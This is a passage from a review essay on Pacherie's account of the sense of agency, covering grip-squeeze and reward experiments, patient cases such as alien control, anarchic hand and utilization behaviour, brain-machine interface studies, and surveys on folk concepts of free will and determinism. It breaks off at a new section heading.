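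The screens looked much the same throughout, but the value of the buckets varied. In the arbitrary condition, no bucket was worth anything, so it did not matter which package participants took. In the easy condition, only the balloons or only the tokens counted. In the hard condition, both counted, so participants had to weigh one against the other. They made 72 choices in each condition.

A tone followed each squeeze after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. After each block they answered eleven questions adapted from a scale for the sense of agency, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for the sense of volition. They also recorded the readiness potential and the force of each squeeze. They proposed force as a new indirect measure, assuming that the more strongly people will an action, the more effort they put into it. Participants did not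 earn more money by squeezing harder.

| Measure | Arbitrary | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deliberation, 0–100 | 20.6 | 65.9 | 86.5 |
| Time to respond, in seconds | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| Sense of volition, 0–100 | 69.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Force, as a percentage of the person's own range | 32.0 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| Average readiness potential, in microvolts | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| Estimate of a 200-millisecond delay | 362 | 363 | 361 |
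| Estimate of a 500-millisecond delay | 486 | 469 | 464 |
| Estimate of an 800-millisecond delay | 607 | 610 | 608 |

Participants felt that they had willed rewarded choices more than arbitrary ones, and they squeezed harder when making them. Pech and colleagues had predicted that harder deliberation would make a further difference to both measures, but it made no difference to either. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. They treated a value above 3 as support for a difference and a value below a third as support for no difference. For the sense of volition, the Bayes factors were 74 and 35 for the comparisons between rewarded and arbitrary choices. The Bayes factor for the comparison between easy and hard choices was 0.04, which is strong evidence that easy and hard choices felt equally willed.

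The readiness potential was larger before rewarded choices, although the evidence was weak in some comparisons. A 2019 experiment by Maoz and others had found the opposite pattern in people choosing which charity should receive a donation. The researchers learned little from binding. Estimates for the 500-millisecond delay were 23 milliseconds shorter for hard choices than for arbitrary ones, which just passed the threshold for a difference. The comparison with easy choices at that delay was inconclusive, and they found no evidence that reward mattered at the other delays. Participants cared about filling a bucket, but the tone marked the selection of a package.

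Pech and colleagues concluded that an action is more volitional when the decision serves a meaningful goal, not when the person has thought harder about it. But the rewarded choices also involved more thought than the arbitrary ones, which might explain the difference in volition. Between the arbitrary and easy conditions, reported deliberation rose by 45 points and the sense of volition by 4.9. Deliberation rose by another 21 points in the hard condition, which should have added about 2.2 points of volition if thought were responsible and its effect grew steadily. Instead, volition fell by about half a point, and the researchers' estimate of the uncertainty makes a rise of more than 0.8 unlikely. Thought might still matter if its effect levels off after a small amount. This check is rough and relies on fewer than half of the sample, because the researchers added the question about deliberation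 only from the 28th participant onwards.

The study is less clear about what made the goal meaningful. Money makes people more alert and eager, and an eager person may squeeze harder and agree more readily that she is in charge. To separate motivation from purpose, an experimenter could pay people the same amount whatever they chose, or give them a purpose without money. Pacherie's sense of having to exert control is also a feeling, which the force of a squeeze doesn't directly measure, since participants could have squeezed slightly harder without noticing.

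Pacherie's account of D-intentions can explain part of the result. A participant choosing between worthless packages has a P-intention to squeeze one of the grips, but can say almost nothing about why she squeezed the left one. When the buckets have value, she also knows her reason for that choice. Her richer awareness of what she is doing comes from the goal, so a harder calculation about how to reach it need not make her feel more like the author of her action. This would also explain why the difference was only about five points out of a hundred, since the senses of initiation and control should have been much the same in all three conditions.

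The questionnaire does not show whether participants felt freer. In a 2015 study by Lau and others, participants did not report feeling freer when a decision involved more alternatives, complexity or uncertainty, although people usually suppose that having more options makes a choice freer. Pech and colleagues see a parallel with their own finding about hard choices. If the feeling of freedom does not grow with the number of options, it probably does not depend simply on how many things a person could do. Neither study asked people to rate freedom, initiation and control separately for the same action, so the relation between the feeling of freedom and Pacherie's components is still unsettled.

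## Evidence from patients and brain stimulation

In healthy people, experimenters can usually weaken one part of the experience of acting only slightly and briefly. Illness or brain damage can remove a part for years while leaving others in place, so Pacherie relies on evidence from patients for several of her distinctions. But many of the reports describe only one patient each, and brain damage rarely affects only one function.

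### Delusions of alien control

A patient with a delusion of alien control believes that someone or something else is controlling her movements. One patient Pacherie quotes said of an arm movement, "I felt like an automaton, guided by a female spirit". Another, quoted in *Difficulties for extending Wegner and colleagues' model of the sense of agency*, said of reaching for a comb that "it is my hand and arm which move". Such patients keep their awareness of action and their sense of ownership, but deny authorship.

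Pacherie, Green and Bayne (2006), in *Phenomenology and delusions*, distinguish four parts of this belief. The patient believes that she is passive, that the movement has an outside cause, that this cause is an agent rather than something like a gust of wind, and that the agent is someone in particular, perhaps God or the experimenter. She may experience all of this and simply believe her experience, or she may have a vaguer experience and form the belief in trying to explain it. In the second case, her description is a poor guide to which component of the sense of agency she has lost.

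Chris Frith's first theory was of the second kind. He distinguished willed intentions, which come from a person's own goals and plans, from stimulus intentions, which something in the surroundings triggers automatically. He proposed that patients had lost awareness of their willed intentions, and with it the feeling of effort that normally accompanies them. He later revised the theory because patients can follow instructions and correct their errors. Pacherie and colleagues add that losing this awareness should only make a willed action feel like an automatic one. Healthy people feel a faint sense of agency even for automatic actions, so the theory doesn't explain why patients feel passive. The psychiatrist Sean Spence also pointed out that Frith had defined willed intentions as conscious, so his patients would have to be unconscious of their own conscious intentions.

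In Frith's revised theory, a fault in prediction leaves a patient unaware of having started her movement. The fault is hard to identify because patients move normally, so the predictions that guide their movements must be sound. Frith and his colleagues therefore suggested that the brain fails to translate these predictions into a form that a person can be conscious of. If the translated predictions were merely inaccurate, the patient would still be aware of them and so of starting to move. If they were accurate but unconscious, her own touch should feel weaker than someone else's, yet these patients can tickle themselves. Pacherie and colleagues conclude that the translated predictions would have to be both inaccurate and unconscious, or missing.

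Even then, the theory would explain only why the patient feels passive and why the movement seems to have an outside cause. In *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) attributed the rest to a faulty belief system, which leads the patient to interpret a strange sensation irrationally.

Pacherie, Green and Bayne preferred a theory developed by Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues, in which the sense that someone else is acting is part of the experience itself. The brain uses many of the same motor representations to prepare an action, to imagine one and to watch someone else act. It therefore needs a further process to determine whose action it is, and an error in this process could make a patient experience her own action as another person's. In two experiments, patients with schizophrenia judged whether a moving hand was theirs. They tended to claim a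 hand shown alone if it made the same type of movement as their own. When they saw their own hand beside another person's, they more often attributed their own hand to the other person.

These errors fit the theory, but recognising a hand by sight is different from feeling that one is moving it. If the theory is right, patients with alien control also gain an experience of someone else's agency in addition to losing a component of their own, and Pacherie's taxonomy does not include that experience.

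Frith's revised theory attributes the delusion to a missing sense of initiation. Pacherie suggests that some patients may instead lose the sense of control after starting the movement normally. The patient who felt guided by a spirit said it had entered him "during" the movement. In her 2007 paper on the sense of control, Pacherie also reports an unpublished observation of patients who moved a cursor on a screen. Some had a normal sense of agency while they could see the cursor, but felt a strong sense of alien control when it passed behind an obstacle.

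One word from a deluded patient is weak evidence about when his experience changed. The cursor observation is more useful because the change followed a visible event. It suggests that these patients relied on sight to make up for poor predictions, though Pacherie did not repeat the observation in her 2008 paper.

### Thought insertion

Some people with schizophrenia say that certain thoughts in their minds are not theirs. One patient attributed the thought "Kill God" to a man called Chris. Many theorists treat this as a mental version of alien control, in which the patient still has a sense of owning the thought but not of producing it.

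Martin and Pacherie (2013), in *Out of nowhere*, object that the same is true of any thought that pops into a healthy person's head. It is also true of thoughts that patients recognize as their own but say an outside force is influencing. They argue that inserted thoughts differ because the patient has lost the sense of ownership, which here means the sense that a thought is one's own. They suggest that the brain normally connects a thought with whatever prompted it, and that when it fails to do so, the thought seems to come from nowhere.

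They support this with evidence that people with schizophrenia have trouble integrating many kinds of information. In one experiment, people counted lines shown very briefly. Patients did worse than healthy people when the lines formed a coherent arrangement but better when the arrangement was random, as one would expect if they grouped the lines less. This evidence makes a general difficulty with integration plausible but does not connect that difficulty to inserted thoughts in particular.

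Seeger (2013), in *Commentary on Martin & Pacherie*, replies that their proposal can be read as a refinement of the theory they reject. The two views are close, since if a thought seems foreign because the patient cannot tell what produced it, the loss of ownership depends on the kind of causal information that other theorists use to explain agency.

### Anarchic hand and utilization behaviour

In *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007), Pacherie compares two disorders in which objects trigger actions that the patient fails to inhibit. People with utilization behaviour use whatever is in front of them, correctly but at the wrong time. The neurologist François Lhermitte put three pairs of glasses, one after another, in front of one such patient, who ended up wearing all three. When another patient heard that the examiner's apartment was a museum, he began to comment on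 the pictures. He then noticed a hammer and nails and hung one of the paintings on the wall.

An anarchic hand also grasps and uses nearby objects skilfully, but the patient is frustrated and tries to stop it. People with utilization behaviour show no surprise at what they do. When Lhermitte asked them why they did it, they gave answers such as "I thought I had to do it".

Pacherie argues that comparators cannot explain this contrast, because motor control seems intact in both disorders. How patients interpret their behaviour explains more. A woman who understands her plans can see that her anarchic hand is not following them, whereas a man with utilization behaviour may accept whatever he does by default. But healthy people don't disown the things they do unintentionally, and they can stop doing them. One man complained that his anarchic hand carried out actions before he had intended them,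 so the problem was not always a conflict with his plans.

Pacherie therefore adds a third source of the sense of agency to the two that she and Bayne had combined. This source is a system, placed between motor control and interpretation, that carries out intentions a person has formed for herself. Pacherie suggests that it produces a feeling of urge or effort. People with utilization behaviour seem to have lost the ability to form such intentions, and are apathetic when nothing around them prompts an action. They cannot experience an action as unwilled because they no longer will anything. People with an anarchic hand still form intentions but cannot carry them out with that hand, so they experience their will as powerless.

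In Pacherie's taxonomy, someone with an anarchic hand keeps the sense of ownership and knows what the hand is doing, but lacks the senses of initiation and control. It is less clear which of these patients with utilization behaviour keep. They do not complain, but this does not show that they have a positive feeling of agency. Some told Lhermitte that they thought he wanted them to use the objects. That is a reasonable guess when a doctor silently puts out a pair of glasses, but it hardly explains why a patient would put on a third pair.

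One patient's case complicates the idea that an anarchic hand is cut off from the person's intentions. He had gripped the examiner's fingers on request and could not let go, however hard he tried. When the examiner told him to let go, he did so at once. He presumably intended to let go both times, but the intention was enough only when combined with a command. Pacherie takes this as a sign that spoken commands can trigger an anarchic hand just as objects do.

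The location of the damage does not show which function patients have lost. Frith and his colleagues attributed the anarchic hand to damage on one side of the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. But *Anarchy in the brain* describes three patients whose damaged areas of grey matter did not overlap. The damage they shared was to the connections between areas.

In *Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2015) describe a patient whose sense of agency was abnormal even for movements the patient meant to make with the anarchic hand. It was abnormal whether or not the patient saw the intended movement, but not when someone else moved the hand. This suggests a wider disturbance of agency than the usual description of an anarchic hand implies. However, the patient had impaired bodily sensation on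 that side, which could have contributed.

### Three patients with unusual losses

DF, the patient who could grasp objects without recognising their shapes, could not tell whether two shapes were the same. Yet when she posted a card through a slot, she turned it to the correct angle. Pacherie took this as evidence that M-intentions may have a format that consciousness cannot use. DF had visual form agnosia, though Pacherie described her as having optic ataxia, a nearly opposite condition in which people recognise objects but have trouble reaching for them.

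The case supports a division between the vision that guides movement and the vision people are conscious of. It does not show that the components of the sense of agency can occur separately, because DF presumably knew she was posting a card and felt that she was doing it.

Ian Waterman, known in the literature as IW, has no feeling of his body's position below the neck, yet he still knows when he has acted. This is a difficulty for Pacherie's 2007 suggestion that the minimal feeling of acting arises when movements and sensations fit together. When Waterman is not looking, he has no sensations from his limbs to fit with his movements. He must know that he has acted in some other way, perhaps from the motor command or from the match between the desired and predicted movement. He might also infer it from remembering what he intended, since a person can know that they have acted without having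 felt it. His case also does not show that he feels in control of a movement he cannot see.

The third patient, RMB, had damage to the left medial frontal lobe. Lionel Naccache and his colleagues gave her the Stroop task, in which people respond to the ink colour of a colour word. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, people have to suppress the response "red". Healthy people are slower on such trials and feel more effort, and the electrical conductance of their skin rises. RMB controlled her responses normally, but her skin conductance did not rise and she felt no effort. She understood that a mismatched word was "a tricky trial" and said it should have been more difficult for her.

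RMB's case is the clearest of the three for Pacherie's taxonomy, because it separates exerting control from feeling that one has to exert it. It also shows that Pacherie's explanation of this feeling is incomplete. She traces it to the corrections a person makes, or to the effort they have planned for in advance. RMB dealt with the conflict between word and ink without this feeling, so something else must be needed to produce it. Naccache and his colleagues suggested that RMB's brain no longer passed on the signals that produce bodily responses to effort.

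In this task, the feeling of effort was not necessary for control. But RMB also did badly on a gambling task in which healthy people gradually learn to choose the better decks of cards. Naccache and his colleagues thought that the absence of feelings had impaired her decisions. Pacherie cautiously concludes that some processes of control may depend on conscious experience while others do not. The gambling result only weakly supports the claim that some do, because the damage could have impaired RMB's learning directly.

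### Parietal damage and brain stimulation

In a 2004 study by Angela Sirigu and her colleagues, patients with parietal damage could judge the timing of their movements but not of their intentions, while patients with damage to the cerebellum could judge both normally. Researchers think both areas help predict the results of movements, with the cerebellum making fast, detailed predictions and the parietal cortex making more general ones. Pacherie therefore connects the cerebellum with M-intentions and the parietal cortex with P-intentions.

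The comparison with cerebellar patients shows that damage to an area involved in prediction does not always have this effect. The parietal patients could time their movements, which shows that they could use the clock. But the moment of an intention is harder to judge than the moment of a movement, so a moderate general impairment might affect only judgments about intentions. The patients could still form intentions and act on them, so they had lost an awareness of intending, or the ability to date it, but not the P-intention itself.

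Surgeons sometimes stimulate a conscious patient's brain with a small electrical current. Itzhak Fried and his colleagues found in 1991 that stimulating the supplementary motor area could make patients feel an urge to move without visibly moving. In 2009 Michel Desmurget, Sirigu and their colleagues reported that stimulating the parietal cortex could also produce an urge to move, and that stronger stimulation could leave patients believing they had moved when they had not.

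These results show that brain activity can produce an urge to move without the movement, and a belief in having moved without feedback from the limb. But an urge is not yet an intention, since a person can feel one and decide to ignore it. The results also leave open whether ordinary urges help cause movements. Electrical stimulation that makes someone see a flash shows that brain activity produces visual experiences, but it doesn't follow that ordinary sight has no effect on what people do.

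Some people who are paralysed on one side after brain damage also believe they have moved. They deny their paralysis, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia, and may say they are raising an arm that is lying still. Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015), in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*, argue that these patients still form intentions normally and predict the movement, but cannot check the prediction against feedback from the limb. If so, predicting a movement can be enough to make someone believe she has acted. But some patients invent excuses when a doctor points out that the arm has not moved, so it is hard to separate what they feel from what they say to defend their earlier claims.

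### Separating intention, movement and effect

In a healthy person, the movement normally follows an intention to move the hand now almost at once. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated the two in a 27-year-old man whose hands had been paralysed for eight years by a spinal injury. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex. When he tried to close his hand, a computer recognised the resulting activity and stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The hand squeezed a ball, and a tone followed 300 milliseconds later.

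The researchers could remove any one of the three events by closing his hand when he had not intended to close it, leaving it still when he had, or omitting the tone. The man watched a clock like Libet's and reported when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved or when the tone had sounded. The table gives his answers in milliseconds relative to when the hand moved, or would have moved. Negative numbers are earlier.

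| Events in the trial | Reported intention | Reported movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | −597 | −526 |
| Movement and tone, without intention | | −355 |
| Intention and tone, without movement | −796 | |

When the man's intention led to a movement, he perceived the two as 71 milliseconds apart. Without an intention, he perceived the movement 171 milliseconds later, and without a movement, he perceived the intention 199 milliseconds earlier. Noel and colleagues concluded that people perceive intentions and movements as closer together in time, much as they do actions and their effects. Removing the intention or the movement did not change the time at which he perceived the tone, which counts against a general disturbance of his timing.

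Pacherie had speculated that the sense of initiation arises when the brain binds the awareness of an intention to the awareness of starting to move, but she had no evidence that such binding occurs. This experiment provides some evidence of it, but the researchers did not ask the man whether he felt that he had started the movement. He may also have used the movement as a clue when judging the time of his intention, as the participants in Banks and Isham's experiments apparently did. Without a movement, he would have lacked that clue, so his answer could have changed even if his brain had not bound the two experiences together.

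The recordings also bear on when people become aware of an intention. Earlier studies found that cells in frontal areas change their activity 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before a person reports intending to move. In this man's primary motor cortex, average activity began to rise within about 120 milliseconds of the reported intention. This fits Pacherie's view that people become aware of an intention late in the preparation of a movement. But when the computer combined the signals from all the electrodes, it distinguished intended from unintended movements about 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved, roughly half a second before the reported intention. These are correlations, so they do not show which activity produced his awareness.

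It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other people. The man had used the device for more than five years, and he judged that his movements and the tones happened about half a second earlier than they did. Noel and colleagues note that his injury or his training may have changed how he perceives time.

Other studies have used such devices to test the sense of agency directly. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people felt less agency when the feedback did not match the brain activity the device had detected, as comparator theories predict. The result also shows that people can feel agency over actions that do not depend on their muscles.

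In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) went further by separating what the same paralysed man saw from what he felt. In the experiment they analysed, he tried to make one of four hand movements on each trial. The device moved his hidden hand either as he intended or in the opposite way, and a virtual hand placed over it independently made either the intended movement or the opposite one. He then answered yes or no to "Was it you who generated the movement?"

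He consistently answered yes when both hands did what he had intended, and no when neither did. When only one did, his answers varied. They depended on the state of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the movement, and hardly at all on which hand had done what he intended. In healthy people using a similar device with electrodes on the scalp, ratings of agency were also related to brain rhythms before the movement.

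These findings support Pacherie's view that the sense of agency depends partly on what happens before a movement. Bertoni and colleagues think the rhythm carries predictions, but it might also affect how much weight the brain gives to the feedback that follows. The yes-or-no question limits what the answers can show about Pacherie's components of the sense of agency. When the man tried to open his hand and it closed, his attempt had set off the wrong movement. He could have felt that he had started it but had no control over it, and neither "yes" nor "no" would have expressed both.

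## Surveys of what people mean by free will

Experiments and studies of patients can show which experiences accompany an action, but not which of them people have in mind when they talk about free will. Researchers have used surveys to find out, but have often failed to separate what people mean by "free will" from what choosing feels like to them. The two could differ. A woman choosing between two jobs might mean by "free will" only that nobody is forcing her, and still feel that nothing in her past has settled which one she will take.

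### How people define free will

Monroe and Malle (2010), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked students at the University of Oregon to explain in their own words "what you think it means to have free will", and 180 gave usable answers. Monroe and Malle later interviewed 39 members of the public. Lam and Yeung (2025) report the results of those interviews in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, a review of 36 psychological studies. The table shows the percentage of people who mentioned each feature. Many mentioned more than one.

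| Feature | 180 students | 39 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Making a choice or decision | 65 | 41 |
| Following one's desires | 33 | 38 |
| Freedom from constraints | 29 | 74 |
| Control over one's actions | 6 | – |
| Rational thought or forethought | 4 | 26 |

Monroe and Malle combined the three most common features of the students' answers into one definition: people have free will when they choose in line with what they want and nothing inside or outside them constrains the choice. Few students mentioned all three, so the definition summarizes the group's answers rather than a typical student's.

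Only one student came close to describing an uncaused will, writing of a decision "completely untouched by outside factors", though this may just mean a decision without constraints. But people often leave out of a definition what they take for granted, so Monroe and Malle challenged the same students with a claim, attributed to neuroscientists, that neural impulses cause all behaviour and that free will is "a false impression". Of the 175 who responded, 49 per cent rejected the claim, 26 per cent accepted it and 25 per cent wavered. Among the 94 who gave a counterargument, 55 per cent insisted that people make choices, 24 per cent said that neural impulses can't explain all behaviour, and 14 per cent said that something else, such as the mind, causes the impulses.

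Monroe and Malle found no sign of an uncaused will in these replies either. They also suggested that the students who accepted the claim were probably compatibilists. This is hard to follow, because those students had just agreed that free will is an illusion if neural impulses cause behaviour, which is closer to incompatibilism. One student who rejected the claim wrote that neural impulses "are caused due to our free will". This could mean that the will is outside the chain of physical causes, or only that thoughts affect the brain.

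### Souls, determinism and outside control

People mention souls more often when a question invites them to. Monroe and Malle asked the 39 interviewees what abilities an artificial organism or robot would need to have free will. The most common answer was the ability to choose, which 81 per cent gave, but 28 per cent said it would need a soul. In a related study by Monroe, Dillon and Malle, 68 per cent of participants believed in souls. However, participants judged whether someone had free will by whether that person could make an intentional and independent choice (Brown University, 2014).

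Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, reached a similar conclusion from five experiments with 1,596 people. In one of their stories, which Mele describes in The Philosophers' Magazine, scientists discover that nobody has a soul, and a man called John keeps a 20-dollar bill that a stranger dropped. Ninety per cent of participants agreed that John had free will, and 87 per cent agreed when he picked the stranger's pocket instead. Across the experiments, people attributed somewhat less free will to someone without a soul, but apparently because they thought such a person would be less able to make conscious decisions.

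A survey by Wisniewski and colleagues, which Lam and Yeung also review, seems to show the reverse. In it, 77 per cent of the 900 American participants and 83 per cent of the 900 Singaporeans thought that free will requires an immaterial soul. But when Eddy Nahmias asked people whether "Humans have free will only because they have nonphysical souls", only 15 to 25 per cent agreed. Agreement with general statements may be a poor guide to what people think about free will. In the Wisniewski survey, 86 per cent of the Americans and 92 per cent of the Singaporeans accepted both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will, although the two contradict each other. The story about John is better evidence because participants had to apply the concept to a case, though the case was only a petty theft.

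The two countries differed much more over determinism than over free will. Among the Americans, 31 per cent believed in determinism, compared with 59 per cent of the Singaporeans, while 82 per cent of the Americans and 85 per cent of the Singaporeans believed in free will. In Istanbul, 630 people questioned on the street also tended to regard free will as compatible with determinism, and even with fate. Samples from outside the United States are unusual, since 29 of the 33 studies whose country Lam and Yeung could establish drew on Americans, many of them students.

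People see outside control as a greater threat to free will than predictability. Shepard and Reuter told 44 students about a technology that could either predict a person's choice from brain activity or manipulate that choice. When the technology only predicted the choice, 86 per cent said that the person had free will, compared with 23 per cent when it manipulated the choice. The students seemed to accept that a choice could be free even if something in the brain settled it in advance, as long as nobody else controlled it.

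### What choosing feels like

Philosophers have long disagreed about the experience of choosing. The libertarian C. A. Campbell reported that it was "quite absolutely" up to him which of two open possibilities he took. John Stuart Mill held that when people imagine having chosen otherwise, they always imagine that something was different beforehand, such as a stronger desire. If determinism were true, an experience like Campbell's would be an illusion, but one like Mill's would not.

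In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) asked 96 students who had not yet studied free will about this disagreement. The students imagined having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and picked the statement that best described what they had in mind. Sixty-two per cent picked Mill's version, that they could have chosen otherwise "only if something had been different", such as their desires. Thirty-five per cent picked Campbell's, that they could have done so "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same". The other 3 per cent picked neither.

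Nahmias and colleagues also found support for Mill in a forgotten experiment that Honoria Wells published in 1927. Six people, including Wells, learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. Over hundreds of trials, they chose which of two to drink and immediately described what had gone through their minds. Many descriptions were passive, such as one person's remark that a liquid called Ziv "seemed to draw me". But when some of them felt that they were missing something in the choice, they were told to look out for it, and soon began to report an experience of "Self-activity". They may have learned to notice something that had been there all along, or to describe their choices in terms of a theory they already knew.

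Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, got the opposite result from Nahmias and colleagues. Their participants faced a simple choice, such as whether to steer a sled left or right at a fork. About nine in ten agreed that it felt as if they could take either option, and only these people continued. They then learned about determinism under the name "causal completeness", the view that what came before fully causes everything that happens, including people's decisions. On this view, if we replayed the past up to when Barack Obama picked Joe Biden as his running mate, including everything in Obama's mind, he would pick Biden again.

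Participants who passed a comprehension test rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with a statement about what would follow if causal completeness were true. Deery and colleagues treated any answer above 4 as incompatibilist.

| Choice | Statement about what would follow | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined sled ride | Something is mistaken about how the decision felt | 27 | 4.93 |
| Sled ride imagined as long past | Something is mistaken about what I said I could have done | 45 | 5.24 |
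| Imagined gift to one of two tree charities | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 35 | 5.60 |
| Real gift to one of two tree charities | Same | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real gift to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | Same | 40 | 5.85 |
| Real choice between two buttons, one of which paid 5 cents | Same | 41 | 5.34 |
| Same buttons, but participants considered their uncertainty | I knew for sure which button paid | 38 | 2.66 |

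The last row was a check on whether participants were simply agreeing with whatever the researchers said about causal completeness. They were not, because they mostly recognized that people in a deterministic world can be ignorant of what will happen.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Deery and colleagues criticised the earlier survey on several grounds. It told students to think "I could have chosen otherwise", although they might not have felt this about the decision they had in mind. It asked about past decisions instead of present ones, and about tough decisions, where "could have chosen otherwise" can have another meaning. For example, Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other when he refused to renounce his writings. He might have been expressing commitment to his cause and still have felt that the decision was up to him.

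One of these explanations is unlikely, because their own participants gave similar answers about the present sled ride and the past one. The difficulty of the decision may matter more. Nahmias and colleagues cite surveys by the psychologist Malcolm Westcott, who asked people how free they felt in seven kinds of situation. People reported feeling least free when deciding between two important and apparently equal options. Trivial choices may be different. In a 2017 study that Mele describes, people read about a man with two job offers and rated how free his action was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.03 when he thought carefully about two very different offers, and 5.51 when he spontaneously signed one of two identical ones. Those people were judging somebody else's action, but perhaps people feel unfree when they are torn over something important and quite free when nothing is at stake. Deery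 and Nahmias (2023) point out in *The Experience of Free Agency* that libertarians sometimes treat torn decisions as the clearest cases of free choice, whereas some compatibilists prefer confident ones.

The two surveys also used different questions. Nahmias and colleagues asked students which description fitted their thought, while Deery and colleagues mostly asked what would follow from determinism. One person could consistently give the majority answer to both. Suppose a student thinks she could have taken the other job only if she had wanted it more. She then learns that, if causal completeness is true, earlier events made her want what she did. She may well agree that in that case she "couldn't really have chosen differently", even if she never felt that she could have chosen differently with the same desires. The training makes this answer even more likely, since it described Obama's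 choice of Biden as something that "had to happen".

Two reviewers raised a similar worry about the word "couldn't". Deery and colleagues replied that their first study used different words and got the same result. The first study did get the same result, but less strongly. Only the 27 people who imagined the sled ride judged whether something was mistaken about how their decision felt, and their average of 4.93 was the lowest of the six results on the ability to choose. The sled may also have been a poor example, since Deery and colleagues themselves thought that people often steer one way or the other without any experience of deciding. Their studies are good evidence that people feel they have open options and think determinism would close them, but weaker evidence that the feeling itself is libertarian.

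Surveys may be unable to establish this. *Introspection and the Phenomenology of Free Will* (2011) questions whether people can tell by introspection if their experience requires determinism to be false, and considers other methods, such as asking them to think aloud. Nahmias and colleagues had asked twelve people to think aloud while choosing between three apartments, and they mostly named the features they liked and disliked. That fits a compatibilist description, but people comparing apartments have little reason to comment on whether their choice is open. Terry Horgan and Deery have each proposed explanations of why an experience compatible with determinism might seem libertarian.

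### Misunderstanding determinism

People who say that determinism would rule out free will may have misunderstood determinism. Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued that many people take it to mean that their own thoughts and desires make no difference to what they do, which they called bypassing. A fatalist, for example, believes she will end up in the same job however hard she thinks about it. Determinism doesn't imply this, since her thinking may be one of the causes that lead her to the job. If this mistake explains most incompatibilist answers, those answers are weak evidence of whether people think free will is compatible with determinism itself.

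Answers also depend on how researchers present a case. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* describes how people tend to hold a particular wrongdoer responsible in a deterministic world but, when the question is abstract, tend to deny that anyone there could be responsible. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe attributed the first answer to an emotional reaction that distorts people's judgment. Murray and Nahmias thought instead that people misunderstood the abstract question.

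Deery and colleagues tried to prevent the mistake by training their participants. They first asked whether Mount St Helens would have erupted without the earthquake that caused the eruption in their example. Anyone who said yes received an explanation and a second, similar question. About 21 per cent of participants got the first question wrong, but 86 per cent of these got the second right. The researchers also checked whether participants understood that earlier events would make Obama's decision to have a soda with dinner inevitable. Only 6 per cent failed the training altogether. In one condition, people who had needed correcting gave less incompatibilist answers than the others, averaging 4.8 compared with 6.0. If confusion were producing incompatibilist answers, theirs should have been more incompatibilist.

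However, the training did not test directly for bypassing. A participant could understand that a volcano needs an earthquake and still believe that in a deterministic world her own thoughts would not affect what she does. The question about Obama's soda does not rule this out, because earlier events could make his decision inevitable with or without his thoughts. A better test would ask whether he would still have had the soda if he had wanted water.

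*Freedom From What?* proposes that people who say a person in a deterministic world acts freely are thinking of freedom from constraint, while those who deny it are thinking of freedom from determination. Its first study supported this for the people who denied freedom, and its second counted against the bypassing explanation. When the people who had denied freedom considered similar cases without determinism, they too seemed to think about freedom from constraint, so the same person can apparently use either idea, depending on what the question brings to mind. This would explain why people rarely mention determinism when they define free will themselves, but it strongly affects many of their answers once a researcher describes it.

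### Changing people's beliefs about free will

If believing in free will contributes to the sense of agency, weakening the belief should weaken the feeling. Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues tested this in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* (2014), with 51 students in two sessions a week apart. In one session the students read an essay by Francis Crick that questioned free will, and in the other they read one by him on consciousness in general.

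After each essay, the students completed two tasks. One measured temporal binding between a key press and a tone. In the other, they learned which colour each of two keys produced, then rated from 1 to 4 whether they or the computer had caused each coloured square. Binding averaged 100 milliseconds after the neutral essay and 77 milliseconds after the essay against free will. The ratings depended strongly on whether the colour was expected and how soon it appeared, but not on which essay the students had read.

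The evidence for an effect on binding is weak. The effect reached significance (*p* = 0.048) only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double the *p*-value. The essay also changed beliefs by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and 11 students believed in free will *more* after reading it. Among the other 40, binding fell from 107 to 71 milliseconds, but Lynn and colleagues described this comparison as exploratory. They acknowledged that the essays differed in length and emotional tone as well as in their claims about free will.

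Lynn and colleagues took the result to show that beliefs influence people's unreflective feeling of control but not their conscious judgments. This assumes that binding measures that feeling, which later experiments have made doubtful. In Pacherie's terms, both tasks also concern the link between a movement and its effect. Someone who has stopped believing in free will has no reason to doubt that her key press turned a square red. She might doubt that she could have pressed the other key, but neither task measured this.

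In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had reported that people cheated more after reading the same essay by Crick. Their first experiment had only 30 participants, and other researchers had difficulty finding such effects. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading arguments against free will lowered people's belief in it and raised their belief in determinism, but there was no evidence of further effects. This makes a single borderline effect on binding harder to trust. Belief in free will may still influence how people feel or behave, since an essay may shift their questionnaire answers without changing a conviction they have held for years.

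Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) offer another explanation for the missing effects. In four studies, they examined whether threats to free will change how much people blame and punish wrongdoers. They argue that a general belief in free will has little or no effect because people judging someone consider whether that person was able to choose, rather than consulting their general belief.

### Pacherie's components in the answers

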